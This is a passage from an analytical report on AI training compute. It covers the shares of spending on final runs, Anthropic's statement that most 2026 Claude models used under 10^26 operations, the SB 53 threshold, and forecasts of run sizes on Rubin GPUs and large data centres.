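| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

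The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models that they never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain because one video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI is a leading developer, so the evidence about the frontier comes from one company in 2024. The shares also measure spending, not operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because they keep chips busier than experiments do. Even so, three companies of very different sizes all spent less than a quarter on the final runs that forecasters usually try to predict.

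### Claude models under 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic reported that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This is hard to reconcile with most outside forecasts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress for most of the recent growth in capabilities and considers public estimates of Claude's training compute typically too high. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some models used considerably less than 10^26 operations (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He also clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

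100,000 Blackwell GPUs at 35% utilisation would take about 13 days to perform 10^26 operations. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from the 2.2 × 10^25 operations OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, it would have reached 1.4 × 10^28 by mid-2026, at least 140 times as much. GPT-4 may have been unusually large for its time, which would exaggerate the gap, and the year's largest training runs may not be Claude models. But Epoch AI acknowledges having little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can be sure that the fivefold trend has continued.

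Anthropic could have afforded much larger runs. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about price and utilisation, 10^26 operations on H100s would cost between $120 million and $560 million. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on research and development compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, so a run of that size would have taken 3 to 14% of that spending. A forecaster who knew every chip's exact specifications and Anthropic's budget could still have overestimated its typical run by a factor of ten.

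Better pretraining is also only one way to improve a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, that had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, which also runs on accelerators, but at low utilisation rates, where the peak performance listed on datasheets is least informative.

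The number also matters legally because California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10^26 operations as a threshold. McCandlish said a rule based only on that figure could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. Using chip trends to predict when developers will cross a legal threshold has the same limitation, because a developer may reach the capabilities that worried lawmakers without crossing it.

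### Compute as a ceiling

Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out larger runs. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, points out that "most" models could exclude Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, due to start in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in BF16, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10^27 in FP8. If the new guess is right, training compute would have to grow about fourfold a year to reach Epoch AI's 2 × 10^29 by the middle of 2030, a little slower than the old trend.

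More compute still helps as algorithms improve. Nesov estimates that methods developed in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective, so 10^26 operations might now produce a model that once needed 3 × 10^26. The same methods would also improve a run of 10^27 operations, so a developer with more chips can still train a stronger model than one with the same methods and fewer chips, if it uses the extra chips.

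Compute is also an input to algorithmic progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.37, and quadrupling it by 1.87. The evaluation organisation METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research work. Tadepalli argues that this share falls below half once the model accounts for growth in research compute. The exponents are a modelling choice, but Tadepalli maintains that the conclusion does not depend on them. Despite the emphasis on algorithms, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

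According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Both companies have been growing faster than the world's supply of compute, which they can do only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that together they had 15 to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, a combined share of 20% that grows by a third each year doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply, and the quality and number of new chips would matter more to the forecast than they do now.

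For a run in the next year or two, the uncertainty lies mostly elsewhere. The table gives a plausible range for each input to a forecast of a leading developer's largest final run on Rubin:

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's gain over the B200, from datasheets | 1.6x | 3.5x | 2.2 |
| Rubin's gain over the B200, measured | 1.9x | 2.7x | 1.4 |
| Utilisation in pretraining | 15% | 35% | 2.3 |
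| Run length | 90 days | 9 months | 3 |
| Share of the company's compute in the run | 7% | 40% | 6 |

MLPerf results have reduced the uncertainty about the chip to a factor of 1.4, but the amount of compute the developer commits to a run still varies by a factor of six. A forecaster should therefore publish both the largest run the hardware allows and the run the developer is likely to choose. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could have performed about 4.6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation if the company had used them all for one run. A run using 7% of that compute would have performed about 3 × 10^26 operations.

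The largest possible run is easier to predict, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and outsiders can watch the construction. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, the whole site could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 operations. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for 1.0 × 10^28 operations by the same calculation. If Meta used only Rubin GPUs, it would need just 420,000 or so to reach that total, because a Rubin's H100-equivalent value is calculated from its peak FP8 performance. At the measured speedup, those GPUs could perform about 7.7 × 10^27 operations.
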